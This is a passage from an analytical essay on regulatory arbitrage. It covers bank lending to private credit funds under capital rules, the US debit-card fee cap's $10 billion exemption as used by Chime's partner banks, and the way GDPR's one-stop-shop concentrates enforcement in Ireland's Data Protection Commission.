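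Some of this difference reflects lower risk. The bank has lent less, and the $100 loan would have to lose more than 35% of its value before the bank lost anything. Even per dollar lent, though, the capital requirement is a fifth of what it was. A bank could also face a separate leverage limit that ignores risk weights. If it had to hold capital equal to 5% of all its assets, it would need $3.25 for the $65.

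The 20% weight is the lowest that the securitisation formula allows, and typical loans to funds have a much larger cushion than they need to qualify for it. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein calculated in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2024) that a pool of loans with no defaults needs a cushion of about 12% to qualify. With a cushion of 30%, the weight stays at 20% until about 17% of the pool has defaulted or fallen seriously behind on payments.

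### Nonbanks with more capital than banks

In a February 2026 draft, Chernenko and colleagues applied bank capital rules to 111 business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to smaller and medium-sized companies and must publish detailed accounts. The median fund had capital equal to 36% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2024, compared with a median of 13% for large US banks. This contradicts a common account of private credit, that higher capital requirements after the financial crisis drove loans to lenders that could operate with less capital.

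The funds' loans are riskier than most bank loans, so Chernenko and colleagues ran the funds through a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test, which simulates a deep recession. Credit losses averaged 16.6% of the funds' assets, and income covered about half of those losses. Only one fund ended below the 4.5% capital minimum for banks. A bank with the same loans would have needed capital of about 10% before the recession, far less than most of the funds had.

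BDCs make up only about a fifth of private credit, and US law limits how much they can borrow. Other private credit funds have no such legal limit and publish less. But the terms of their bank loans restrict them about as tightly, and in a survey of fund managers the two groups reported similar levels of debt. The 36% is probably a fair guide to ordinary direct-lending funds, but not to every nonbank that makes corporate loans.

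This evidence rules out the simplest form of capital arbitrage, in which a loan moves to wherever it needs the least capital. In the earlier example, the direct loan has $10 of bank capital behind it. When the bank lends through the fund, it supplies only $1.30 of capital because the fund's investors supply $35, so the loan has more capital behind it in total.

### Why banks would rather lend to the funds

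Banks can borrow more cheaply than funds, so it is puzzling that they do not make more of these loans themselves. Chernenko and colleagues answer by comparing a bank's return on its own capital from the two kinds of lending. Medium-sized companies pay about 650 basis points, or 6.5 percentage points, above a benchmark interest rate, including fees. Funds pay banks only about 265 basis points above it. The loan to the fund still gives the bank a much higher return:

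| Per $100 lent by the bank | Loan to a company | Loan to a fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interest and fees | $11.03 | $7.18 |
| Expected losses | $1.60 | $0.01 |
| Running costs | $1.38 | $0.20 |
| Cost of borrowed money | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| Profit after 25% tax | $2.66 | $1.17 |
| Bank's capital | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| Return on capital | 13.3% | 29.3% |

The calculation assumes that the bank aims to hold capital equal to 20% of its risk-weighted loans, twice the figure in the earlier example, because these companies are risky enough to do badly in a stress test. The running costs of loans to funds are also partly a guess, but they would have to be about six times higher to remove the advantage.

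Capital rules still matter a great deal. If loans to funds had a 100% risk weight and nothing else changed, the return on them would fall to about 9%, below the return on lending to companies. The two returns would be equal at a weight of about 55%. The 20% weight on loans to funds therefore helps to explain why banks finance the funds so readily, and the fact that the funds are well capitalised does not show that capital rules had little effect.

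Competition ought to reduce such high returns, and Chernenko and colleagues suggest several reasons why it has not. Learning to structure loans that qualify for the 20% weight costs money, and smaller banks may not lend enough to justify the expense. This expense is the fixed cost *S* in the break-even calculation, and it favours large banks in the same way. Among banks with more than $100 billion in assets, those that lend heavily to nonbanks tend to use this treatment, but the relationship is much weaker among smaller banks. The returns may also be lower than they look if part of the interest pays banks for promising to provide cash in a crisis, when cash is scarce.

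### Managing the funds for a fee

Some banks, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, also run private credit funds themselves through their asset management businesses. Outside investors supply the funds' capital and bear their losses, while the bank earns fees. Fees average about 3.1% of assets a year at listed business development companies and 1.7% at unlisted ones.

A bank that does this gives up its cheap funding, since the fund has to borrow at market rates. If the bank can borrow one percentage point more cheaply than the fund, Chernenko and colleagues estimate that the advantage is worth $10.80 for every $100 of loans, after tax and over the long run. The fund saves about $5 because it pays no tax of its own. It can make up the other $5.80 only if its annual running costs are lower than the bank's by about 0.43% of the loans. Chernenko and colleagues estimate a fund's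 costs at 1.38%, so the bank's would have to be roughly a third higher.

Chernenko and colleagues think supervision could plausibly add this much. In June 2024 the 26 US banks with more than $100 billion in assets had 347 unresolved criticisms from examiners, about two-thirds of them concerning governance and controls. The leveraged-lending guidance was another possible cost, and BDCs often lend to companies with debt above its marker of six times EBITDA. Chernenko and colleagues call this "supervisory arbitrage", meaning that the bank moves the business mainly to escape examiners rather than capital requirements.

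Nobody has observed the extra cost directly. Chernenko and colleagues infer from banks' behavior that it must be large. To explain that behavior, the bank's running costs would need to be only 2% higher than the fund's if the funding advantage is half a percentage point, but 63% higher if it is 1.55 points. The tax saving is also unrelated to supervision. Banks might prefer fees for other reasons too, such as fund investors paying more than the managers' skill is worth. Chernenko and colleagues found no good evidence of overpayment but could not rule it out.

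Large banks do better here than they did in the mortgage case. They earn interest from the funds while putting little capital at risk, or earn fees for managing other people's money. The funds' managers also gain, possibly more than the banks. Chernenko and colleagues assume that the managers collect all of the extra profit through fees, leaving the fund's investors with no more than a normal return for the risk.

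### Whether private credit replaces bank loans

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, mostly blames regulation for the decline in banks' share of corporate lending. In a May speech, *When Regulation Reshapes Markets* (Bowman, 2026), she said that this share fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025 and that there was "no mystery" about the cause. In her view, some requirements introduced after the crisis were excessive for the risks involved. She described the favourable treatment of loans to funds as a "perverse incentive" for banks to finance intermediaries instead of companies.

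The incentive is real, but Bowman's figures do not show how much of the decline it caused. She also put private credit at only about 10% of US corporate borrowing. If that share and the 19-point fall are measured on the same base, private credit could account for at most about half of the fall, even if all its loans would otherwise have come from banks. Many would not have, because BDCs and large banks lend largely to different borrowers. Bowman said that BDCs make most of their loans at 4 percentage points or more above the benchmark, while large banks make most of theirs at 2 points or less.

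The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Examining the Relationship Between Bank Lending and Private Credit* (2025) finds no evidence that private credit replaces bank loans. The Committee, a research organisation with members from finance, business and universities, studied US companies from 2008 to 2023. Companies that borrowed from private credit funds were more likely to borrow from banks as well, and economy-wide totals also showed no sign of replacement. The Managed Funds Association, which represents investment funds, supported the research. The Committee uses its findings to argue against proposals for stricter regulation of private credit.

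Two earlier studies that the Committee reviews support the same conclusion. Haque and colleagues found that about half of the companies borrowing from private lenders also had bank loans. In a 2021 survey by Block and colleagues, fund managers thought that about half of their borrowers could not have borrowed from a bank. But the Committee acknowledges that the survey did not cover whether regulation was the reason. If a bank turns a company away because examiners would object, a fund that lends to that company is both providing new credit and taking business that regulation pushed out of banks.

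A company that borrows from both banks and funds could still have moved most of its borrowing from one to the other. Suppose it had a $50 million bank loan and a $10 million bank credit line for short-term needs, then replaced the loan with one from a fund and kept the credit line. The Committee's firm-level comparison would count it as borrowing from both, although the bank has lost most of the business. Chernenko and colleagues cite evidence that banks often provide credit lines to companies whose longer loans come from funds. A growing company may also borrow more from both. The positive relationship therefore makes wholesale replacement less likely, but it doesn't show how much banks would have lent under lighter rules.

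The Committee also cites a 2024 study by Erel and Inozemtsev, which instead attributed the shift from banks to nonbanks mainly to regulatory arbitrage. The evidence that regulation was a major cause is stronger for mortgages, where rule changes affected some places more than others. For private credit, there is good evidence that the rules encourage banks to finance funds, but much less evidence on how many of the funds' loans banks would otherwise have made.

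### Losses and withdrawals

In the same speech, Bowman said that recent bankruptcies had caused losses at both banks and nonbanks and raised doubts about the quality of private loans. Investors were also worried about loans to software companies and other businesses that AI might harm. Some funds had faced a wave of investors asking for their money back.

The requests were concentrated at BDCs that limit how much investors can withdraw. Such a fund typically offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares each quarter, and its board can suspend the offer. These limits make the fund less likely to have to sell its loans in a hurry, but investors may have to wait for their money.

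Banks kept lending to the funds despite the withdrawals, and Bowman said their commitments had grown significantly over the past year. She considered the loans well secured and thought the funds' losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks.

A fund can run into trouble long before its bank does. For example, a fund with loans worth $100 million might have borrowed the full $65 million that its bank allows. If the loans fall in value to $90 million, the bank will lend only $58.5 million against them, so the fund has to find $6.5 million. It can ask its investors for more money, sell loans or stop making new ones. Most BDCs borrow less than the maximum, which gives them some room to absorb losses. But Chernenko and colleagues warn that these limits could make even well-capitalised funds cut their lending in a crisis, and companies that had left banks for funds might then struggle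 to borrow.

Supervisors also have trouble seeing the risk. The industry code banks use to report loans to "other financial vehicles" combines private credit funds with hedge funds, private equity funds and several other kinds of borrower. Bowman said the Federal Reserve would require the largest banks to report the assets, income and debt of the nonbanks they lend to.

### The 2026 capital proposal

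Bowman's main remedy is to reduce the capital banks need for direct lending. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued three proposals that replaced an unpopular plan from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The risk weight would generally fall from 100% to 65% for loans to companies that the lending bank considers investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. In the earlier example, a direct $100 loan to such a company would need $6.50 of capital instead of $10. If the weight on loans to funds stayed at 20%, the bank would still need only $1.30 to supply $65 through a fund.

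The change would help banks compete for safer companies, but few of the funds' current borrowers are investment grade. Most have credit assessments of B-minus or lower, well below that level. Bowman accepts that some of this lending belongs outside banks, with investors who have agreed to commit their money for longer. The proposal could therefore achieve her aims without bringing much of the private credit market back to banks.

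The proposal would also loosen the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, one of the four shocks that Buchak and colleagues studied. Banks must now subtract these rights from their capital once they exceed a limit. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the proposal would end the subtraction. The rights would still have a risk weight of 250%, so $100 of them would need $25 of capital at a 10% requirement. In June, banking and housing groups asked for changes to the proposal, citing this weight among their concerns (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). If the 2013 rule drove banks out of mortgages, they should regain some of the market where they hold the most servicing rights, which would test the earlier results.

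The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve them by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. According to Gayed, its board has scheduled the vote for 10 December.

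## The US debit-card fee cap and banks under $10 billion

US lending regulation is stricter for banks than for nonbanks. Debit-card fee regulation is stricter for banks with at least $10 billion in assets than for smaller ones, and several technology companies have built their businesses around these smaller banks.

When a customer pays by debit card, the merchant's bank pays a fee called interchange to the bank that issued the card, then recovers it from the merchant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the amount. Debit interchange in the United States totaled $34.12 billion in 2023, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In 2010 Congress passed the Durbin Amendment, which required these fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the issuer's costs and left the Federal Reserve to set the standard. Issuers with less than $10 billion in assets are exempt.

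### The cap on a $50 purchase

Since October 2011, the maximum fee has been 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, according to the Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing*. That comes to 23.5 cents on a $50 purchase. An issuer that meets certain fraud-prevention standards can charge one cent more.

The Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network* reports that the average fee on exempt cards in 2024 was 51 cents, on an average purchase of $42.27. Under the cap, the most an issuer could have received on that purchase was about 24 cents. At the same percentage, an exempt issuer would receive about 60 cents on a $50 purchase, though the actual fee is probably a little lower because part of it is usually a flat amount. The average also includes some cards from large banks, because certain prepaid and government-benefit cards are exempt regardless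 of who issues them.

The law allows networks to set higher fees for small issuers but does not require it, so the value of the exemption depends on the network. On Visa and Mastercard, exempt issuers receive an average of 60 cents or more, compared with 22 to 24 cents for covered issuers. On the smaller networks that mostly handle purchases with a PIN, exempt issuers receive an average of 26 cents, hardly more than covered ones.

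### Chime and its partner banks

Chime is a technology company that offers accounts without monthly fees through a phone app, though many of its customers think of it as their bank. Two small banks, The Bancorp Bank and Stride Bank, hold the deposits and issue the Visa cards, while Chime finds the customers, runs the app and answers questions. The banks provide the charter, deposit insurance and right to issue cards that Chime lacks. Their size also matters, because a bank with $10 billion in assets could provide the same services but would receive less than half the debit-card fee.

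In 2024 Chime made $1.3 billion from payments, 76% of its revenue, according to the share-offering document quoted in PYMNTS's *Chime Sets Sights on the Affluent Consumer*. Chime warned investors in the document that it depended in part on its partner banks continuing to qualify for the exemption. Chime ended 2025 with 9.5 million active members and annual revenue of $2.2 billion, according to its *2025 Letter to Shareholders*.

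An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) estimated that Chime keeps about 1% of what its customers spend by debit card. The average exempt purchase on Visa, Mastercard and similar networks is about $43 and carries a fee of 61 cents. Chime would keep about 43 cents of that fee, leaving 18 cents for the partner bank and other costs. A large bank subject to the cap could collect at most 24 cents on the same purchase, well below Chime's share.

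Chime reported that its members spent $34.4 billion on their cards in the last quarter of 2025. If their purchases were like the average exempt one, they made about 790 million purchases, and the cap would have cost Chime and its banks together about 37 cents on each, or roughly $290 million in the quarter. The true figure is lower because some of that spending was on Chime's credit card, which the cap doesn't cover. But Chime's adjusted EBITDA for the quarter was $57 million, so even a much smaller loss would have been serious.

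### Why the size test misses Chime

An issuer is exempt from the fee cap if it holds the account the customer is spending from and its assets, together with those of its affiliates, are below $10 billion. The Federal Reserve measures assets at the end of each year and publishes lists of exempt and non-exempt institutions, which card networks can rely on.

Affiliation depends on control, and a company controls a bank for this purpose if it owns at least a quarter of the bank's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control where a company has a controlling influence over how the bank is run. A large customer with a contract does not normally meet any of these tests. A small bank would therefore lose its exemption if a retailer with $100 billion in assets bought it, but would keep the exemption if the retailer only contracted with it to issue the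 same cards to the same shoppers. Revenue thresholds in some US state AI laws raise the same question of which companies' money counts toward the limit.

The second condition stops large banks from copying Chime, which had no deposits of its own to lose. The small bank that issues the cards must also hold the accounts, so JPMorgan could not pay one to issue its customers' cards without giving up their deposits, which are a large part of why a bank wants customers.

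The regulation also forbids issuers subject to the cap from circumventing it, and regulators judge circumvention on all the facts of a case. Chime is not an issuer, and its partner banks are not subject to the cap, so neither violates this ban. The expected penalty in the break-even calculation is therefore zero, and Chime and its partner banks can divide the entire extra fee.

A technology company's customer deposits add to its partner bank's assets, so a growing company can push the bank toward $10 billion. The company then spreads new accounts over more banks to keep each one below that threshold. ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*, which is critical of the cap, reports that companies tend to use up one bank's room under the threshold before looking for another, and says this suggests that a single bank would be more efficient. That seems right, although a company might also want a second bank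 in case the first has problems.

A large bank with enough money can also escape the cap by buying a card network and issuing cards on it. The cap applies to systems in which a network sets a fee that passes from merchants to a separate issuer. Discover was outside the cap because it owned the network on which it issued cards, and ICLE argues that this was part of the reason Capital One bought it. The deal was worth about $35 billion, so very few banks could have considered it.

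### The Synapse collapse

Chime contracts with its banks directly. Many smaller apps instead used intermediaries like Synapse, which failed in 2024. Synapse connected apps such as Yotta, which offered savings accounts with prizes, to several small banks. The banks kept customers' money in pooled accounts, while Synapse kept the ledger that showed how much belonged to each person.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, Evolve Bank & Trust, one of the partner banks, lost access to Synapse's system and froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people could not reach their money. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee and a former head of the FDIC, reported that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed.

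It was hard to say which bank should make up the difference. Suppose a ledger shows that customers own $100 million across two banks, but one holds $50 million and the other $40 million. If nobody trusts the ledger's record of how much went to each bank, each can argue that the missing $10 million should be at the other. Deposit insurance did not help because it pays out only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. Many customers had seen "FDIC insured" in an app and did not know about this limit.

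The fee cap is only partly to blame. An app without a charter needs a partner bank whether or not small banks earn higher fees, and people lost track of the money because of bad record-keeping. But the cap gives apps a reason to choose small banks and to use several of them, and each extra bank adds another set of records that has to match.

### What crossing $10 billion costs a bank

The economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used banks' behaviour to estimate the cost of crossing a size threshold. If an unusual number of banks keep their assets just below a threshold, they must expect to lose something by crossing it, and the more growth they give up, the larger the expected loss. ICLE reports that the three found banks holding back at $10 billion and $50 billion, where rules changed, but not at other round numbers such as $20 billion or $40 billion. They put the cost at about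 0.41% of annual profit at $10 billion and 0.11% at $50 billion. At $50 billion, that came to $4.16 million a year, or the pay of about 52 compliance officers.

The first of these figures is surprisingly small. A bank with $100 million in annual profit would lose only $410,000. ICLE says this is because the estimates cover the direct costs of compliance and leave out lost card fees. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the method, because a bank that stays small to protect its card fees would also be just below the threshold, which should raise the estimate.

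Part of the answer may be that card fees matter a lot to a few banks and little to the rest. At the 2024 averages, a bank loses about 27 cents per debit purchase when the cap starts to apply. If our bank's customers make 20 million purchases a year, it loses $5.4 million, or about 5% of its profit. If it issues cards for a popular app and handles 200 million purchases, the loss is $54 million, though its contract may put most of that on the app. An average across all banks near the threshold is therefore a poor guide to the ones that technology companies use.

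ICLE also reviews research that found banks changed their growth plans around the $10 billion threshold. Hailey Ballew and colleagues found that after 2010 banks lingered between $8 billion and $10 billion, then grew quickly from $10 billion to $12 billion. Shradha Bindal and colleagues found that banks just under the threshold were 13% to 30% more likely to pursue an acquisition than banks of other sizes. Once a bank has to accept the lower fees, it has less reason to limit its growth. Card fees don't fully explain either result, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also begins to supervise banks at $10 billion.

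### Who gets the extra fee

Technology companies are the obvious winners from the exemption, and Chime could hardly exist in its present form without it. Chime has spent much of the fee income on attracting customers and giving them free services, and little of it has so far reached shareholders as profit. In the last quarter of 2025, the company had a net loss of $45 million while revenue was growing fast.

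The partner banks gain deposits and a share of the fees. Community banks say this income helps them keep serving their own towns. But ICLE worries that a bank dependent on one big app will turn away local deposits and loans to stay under $10 billion. It doesn't measure how often this happens and says more research is needed.

Customers with little money probably gain too. Large banks lost an estimated $6.5 billion to $9.4 billion a year in fees, and ICLE argues that they recovered much of it from account holders. The share of accounts with free checking fell from about 76% in 2009 to 38% in 2013. The cap was probably not the only cause, since very low interest rates and new limits on overdraft fees also made small accounts less profitable in those years. The decline left a gap in the market for Chime, whose free accounts depend on a fee that large banks can no longer charge.

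Merchants pay for the exemption. A purchase with an exempt Visa debit card costs the merchant's side nearly 40 cents more than the same purchase with a large bank's card, and merchants can do little to avoid the higher fee. They can offer a discount for paying by debit, but the card networks are allowed to forbid discounts that depend on which bank issued the card.

Whether shoppers pay through higher prices is less clear. ICLE cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in which about three-quarters of merchants had not changed their prices after the cap, and more had raised them than lowered them. ICLE takes this as evidence that merchants kept the savings, but a survey would struggle to detect savings that were passed on. The average fee on covered Visa and Mastercard purchases fell by about 34 cents in 2011, which is less than 1% of a $40 purchase, and only some customers pay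 by debit card. A shop could pass that on over several years without its owner thinking of it as a price cut.

### Whether exempt banks lost money as well

The Electronic Payments Coalition, which represents card networks, banks and credit unions, says the exemption has not protected small issuers. In *What Exemption?*, it claims that these issuers received over $15 billion less between 2011 and 2023 than they would have at the old rates. The coalition opposes the cap and has an interest in showing that it hurt small banks.

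The Durbin Amendment also requires every debit card, from a bank of any size, to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and lets the merchant choose between them. The Kansas City Fed points out that this could lower exempt issuers' fees by making networks compete for merchants.

The Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction by Network Type Chart* (2025) lets us check:

| Average fee per purchase | Early 2011 | Late 2011 | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
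|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exempt, Visa/Mastercard type | 53¢ | 51¢ | 52¢ | 64¢ | 61¢ |
| Exempt, PIN type | 32¢ | 31¢ | 25¢ | 27¢ | 26¢ |
| Covered, Visa/Mastercard type | 58¢ | 24¢ | 22¢ | 23¢ | 22¢ |
| Covered, PIN type | 34¢ | 23¢ | 24¢ | 24¢ | 24¢ |

The fee for exempt issuers fell by about a fifth on the PIN networks but rose by 15% on the larger networks. Across all networks, their average fee rose from 43 cents after the rule took effect to 52 cents in 2021, according to RegReport's *Debit, prepaid card transactions slowed down in 2021-23* (2025).

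The coalition arrives at a loss by adjusting for inflation. By its figures, prices have risen about 39% since 2011, so a 53-cent fee would have to be 74 cents today to buy as much. After inflation, the fee per purchase has fallen even on the larger networks. But calling this a loss assumes that networks would otherwise have raised the fee in line with inflation, and the coalition gives no reason to think so. The data are also averages per purchase, and a bank can earn more in total from a lower fee if its customers use their cards more often. Small issuers may well have lost something to competition between networks, but they lost far less than covered banks, and those that issue cards for technology companies have mostly been on the networks where fees went up.

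### The court cases and the 2026 bill

The cap may change. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that the cap was too high because the Federal Reserve had counted costs that Congress did not allow. A federal judge agreed in August 2025. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 a panel of the Eighth Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the decision and told the Federal Reserve to rewrite the rule. The ruling does not take effect until the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal.

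Other courts have sided with the Federal Reserve. An appeals court in Washington upheld the cap in 2014, when judges still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court has since ended that practice. A federal court in Kentucky also rejected a challenge from Linney's, a pizza business. The Sixth Circuit had not yet ruled on that appeal in early November, according to an update alongside ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo have the most to lose, according to Pizzolato's *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (2026).

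A lower cap would make the exemption more valuable. The Federal Reserve proposed reducing the 21-cent base to 14.4 cents in October 2023, before the North Dakota ruling. If exempt fees stayed the same, that change alone would add 6.6 cents per purchase to a small partner bank's advantage. Merchants would save on cards from large banks, but technology companies would have more reason to avoid those banks. If the courts struck down the rule and nothing replaced it, the exemption would be worth nothing, because large banks could charge the higher fees too. The North Dakota judge put his decision on hold partly to avoid leaving the fees unregulated.

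In February 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Katie Britt introduced the Community Bank Relief Act, and Representative Andy Barr was preparing a House version. The bill would raise the $10 billion threshold to more than $15 billion to account for inflation since 2010 (Nawrocki 2026, *Who Wins If the Debit Fee Cap Limit Gets Raised?*). About 80 banks were above the threshold in 2010, and about 130 are now. ICLE calculates that indexing it to inflation would have kept roughly 24 of the banks that have crossed it since 2010 below it.

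Those banks would gain directly. Chime and Dave, another app that relies on small banks, would also gain, because they would have more partners to choose from and each partner could hold 50% more in assets before losing the exemption. The bill would not change whose assets count, and a bank that grew past the new threshold would face the same sudden drop in fees.

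## European privacy law and the choice of regulator

The European Union's privacy law, unlike US banking law, applies the same rules to every company, but the location of a company's European headquarters largely determines which national authority enforces them. The closest American parallel is Countrywide's move from one federal bank supervisor to a more lenient one.

Since 25 May 2018, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has governed how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state has its own enforcement authority, so a social network with users across the EU could in principle face 27 investigations of the same conduct. To avoid this, the GDPR gives the company a single authority to deal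 with, under a system called the "one-stop-shop".

### How a case moves through the one-stop-shop

Under Article 56, the lead authority in a company's cross-border cases is that of the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts as the main establishment instead. A nominal office in Dublin is therefore not enough to make the Irish authority the lead. People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which then passes the case on. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and may have to answer to the authorities of every member state.

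Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two more weeks to respond. This often resolves the disagreement. In a 2025 case about a suspended Microsoft account, one authority objected to the Irish draft, and all of them accepted a revised version.

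If the lead authority rejects an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board must also rule if the lead authority considers an objection irrelevant or poorly reasoned (EDPB, 2021). It has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month for complex cases. If it still can't agree, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

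The other authorities can outvote the lead authority, but only after it has produced a draft decision. Until then, the lead authority controls the pace of the investigation and much of its scope.

### Why so many cases go to Dublin

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for Meta, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, among others. Ireland attracted US technology companies with an English-speaking workforce inside the EU and a low corporate tax rate, which was long 12.5% on trading profits. Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, a decade before the one-stop-shop began. They can't have chosen Ireland for its GDPR regulator, although the regulator might be a reason to stay.

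These companies also matter to Ireland's public finances. Meta's Irish company had a corporation tax charge of €478 million last year, according to The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). The DPC is legally independent, but critics have reason to suspect that Ireland is reluctant to upset such large taxpayers.

In one well-documented case, a company changed its legal arrangements in a way that affected which authority regulated it. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, having found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about personal data. Google therefore had no main establishment in the EU, and France could act alone. The next day, under a plan it had announced the month before, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. This brought Google under the one-stop-shop,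 which gives a company a single lead authority, but it doesn't show that Google was looking for a lenient regulator. Any company with users in many countries would rather deal with one authority than with 27, even if that one is strict.

### WhatsApp's fine, from €50 million to €225 million

The Board overruled Ireland, for example, on the fine for WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta. After the GDPR took effect, users and non-users complained to the DPC about how WhatsApp handled their data. In December 2018 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp had told people enough about this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). In December 2020 the DPC sent the other authorities a draft decision that proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

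Eight authorities objected, and the DPC referred the dispute to the Board. On 28 July 2021 the Board told the DPC to find more violations and raise the fine substantially, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. The DPC had planned to base the fine only on the gravest of several linked violations, but the Board wanted it to reflect all of them. The Board also told the DPC to consider the whole Facebook group's turnover when judging whether the fine was large enough to deter. The DPC's final decision in August 2021 imposed fines totalling €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

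The process took about 32 months, and 24 of those had passed before the other authorities saw a draft, so disagreement between regulators was not the main cause of delay. The case has since spent much longer in the courts, where WhatsApp challenged both the Irish decision and the Board's.

### Money, time and unpaid fines

The DPC's budget grew quickly, from €11.7 million in 2018 to €23.2 million in 2022, according to a reply in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2022). The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a budget of €29.12 million for 2025 and 295 staff at the end of that year. New cases rose 45% in 2025 to 16,160. Many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of their documents.

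The DPC asked for €39.8 million for 2026, according to TheStory.ie's *DPC looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025). It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for enforcing the Digital Services Act alone. The government raised the DPC's budget by about €3 million, or 10.2%, which would pay for 24 more staff, according to Irish Legal News' *Justice allocated €6.2bn in Budget 2026*.

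A lack of money does not explain everything, however. The DPC left €9.05 million unspent in 2023, according to *Vote 44 Data Protection Commission*, the account it prepared for the state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. In 2025 the DPC told the government that it was no longer underspending, and that it could have hired more people that year if the government had not made it pause recruitment for several weeks.

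Large cases at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can take most of a decade. On 21 September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, in an inquiry it had opened in 2020 after consumer groups complained (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Some of the complaints dated from 2018, according to an Irish Times article, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). In another case, Meta refused a person's 2018 request for a copy of the data it held about them. The DPC reached a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged that draft in court.

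Cases against Irish public bodies can be just as slow. In October 2019, the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its investigation reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. No foreign regulator had to approve that draft, and the hospital did not have a large team of corporate lawyers. This suggests at least some of the delay comes from how the DPC works rather than from favouritism towards technology companies.

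Collecting the fines takes even longer. By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies and public bodies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than half of one percent. In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education board that had accepted the findings against it.

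An Irish court must confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it, and a company that appeals can delay confirmation for years. LinkedIn appealed in November 2024 against fines totalling €310 million. More than a year later the High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal the law allowed, including whether LinkedIn could introduce new evidence. Meta persuaded the same court to postpone one of its appeals until the EU courts had ruled on WhatsApp's, though the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2025.

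A delayed fine costs a company less, but the company still owes it. If a company owes €500 million, can earn 8% a year on its money and pays no interest on the fine, paying five years late reduces the cost to about €340 million in today's money. Meta's Irish company has set aside €4 billion for data-protection fines, which suggests that it expects to pay a good deal eventually. The low collection rate is therefore not the probability *p* of a penalty in the break-even calculation, because many of the uncollected fines are late and the courts have not cancelled them.

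For some companies, an order to change their conduct matters more than the fine. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China access European users' data without adequate protection, and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok told the High Court that complying would cost billions of dollars and mean relocating thousands of staff. The court suspended the orders in November while the appeal continued. In June 2026 the court upheld the findings and the fine but told the DPC to reconsider the ban, according to *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime. If its estimate is roughly right, continuing them is worth more to the company than delaying payment of the €530 million fine for years.

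### Whether Ireland is lenient

The DPC has complained of an "unfair narrative" that it is soft on large technology companies. The size of its fines is the strongest evidence on its side. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer* cites a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, which found that Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines. Ireland's fines totalled almost four times those of France, which ranked second.

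Those totals partly reflect where the companies are based. An authority that is the lead regulator for Meta, Google and TikTok will impose larger fines than one that mostly deals with local businesses, even if it is more lenient for a given violation. The Board also raised several of the Irish fines. The largest was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and the Irish authority's draft decision had proposed no fine.

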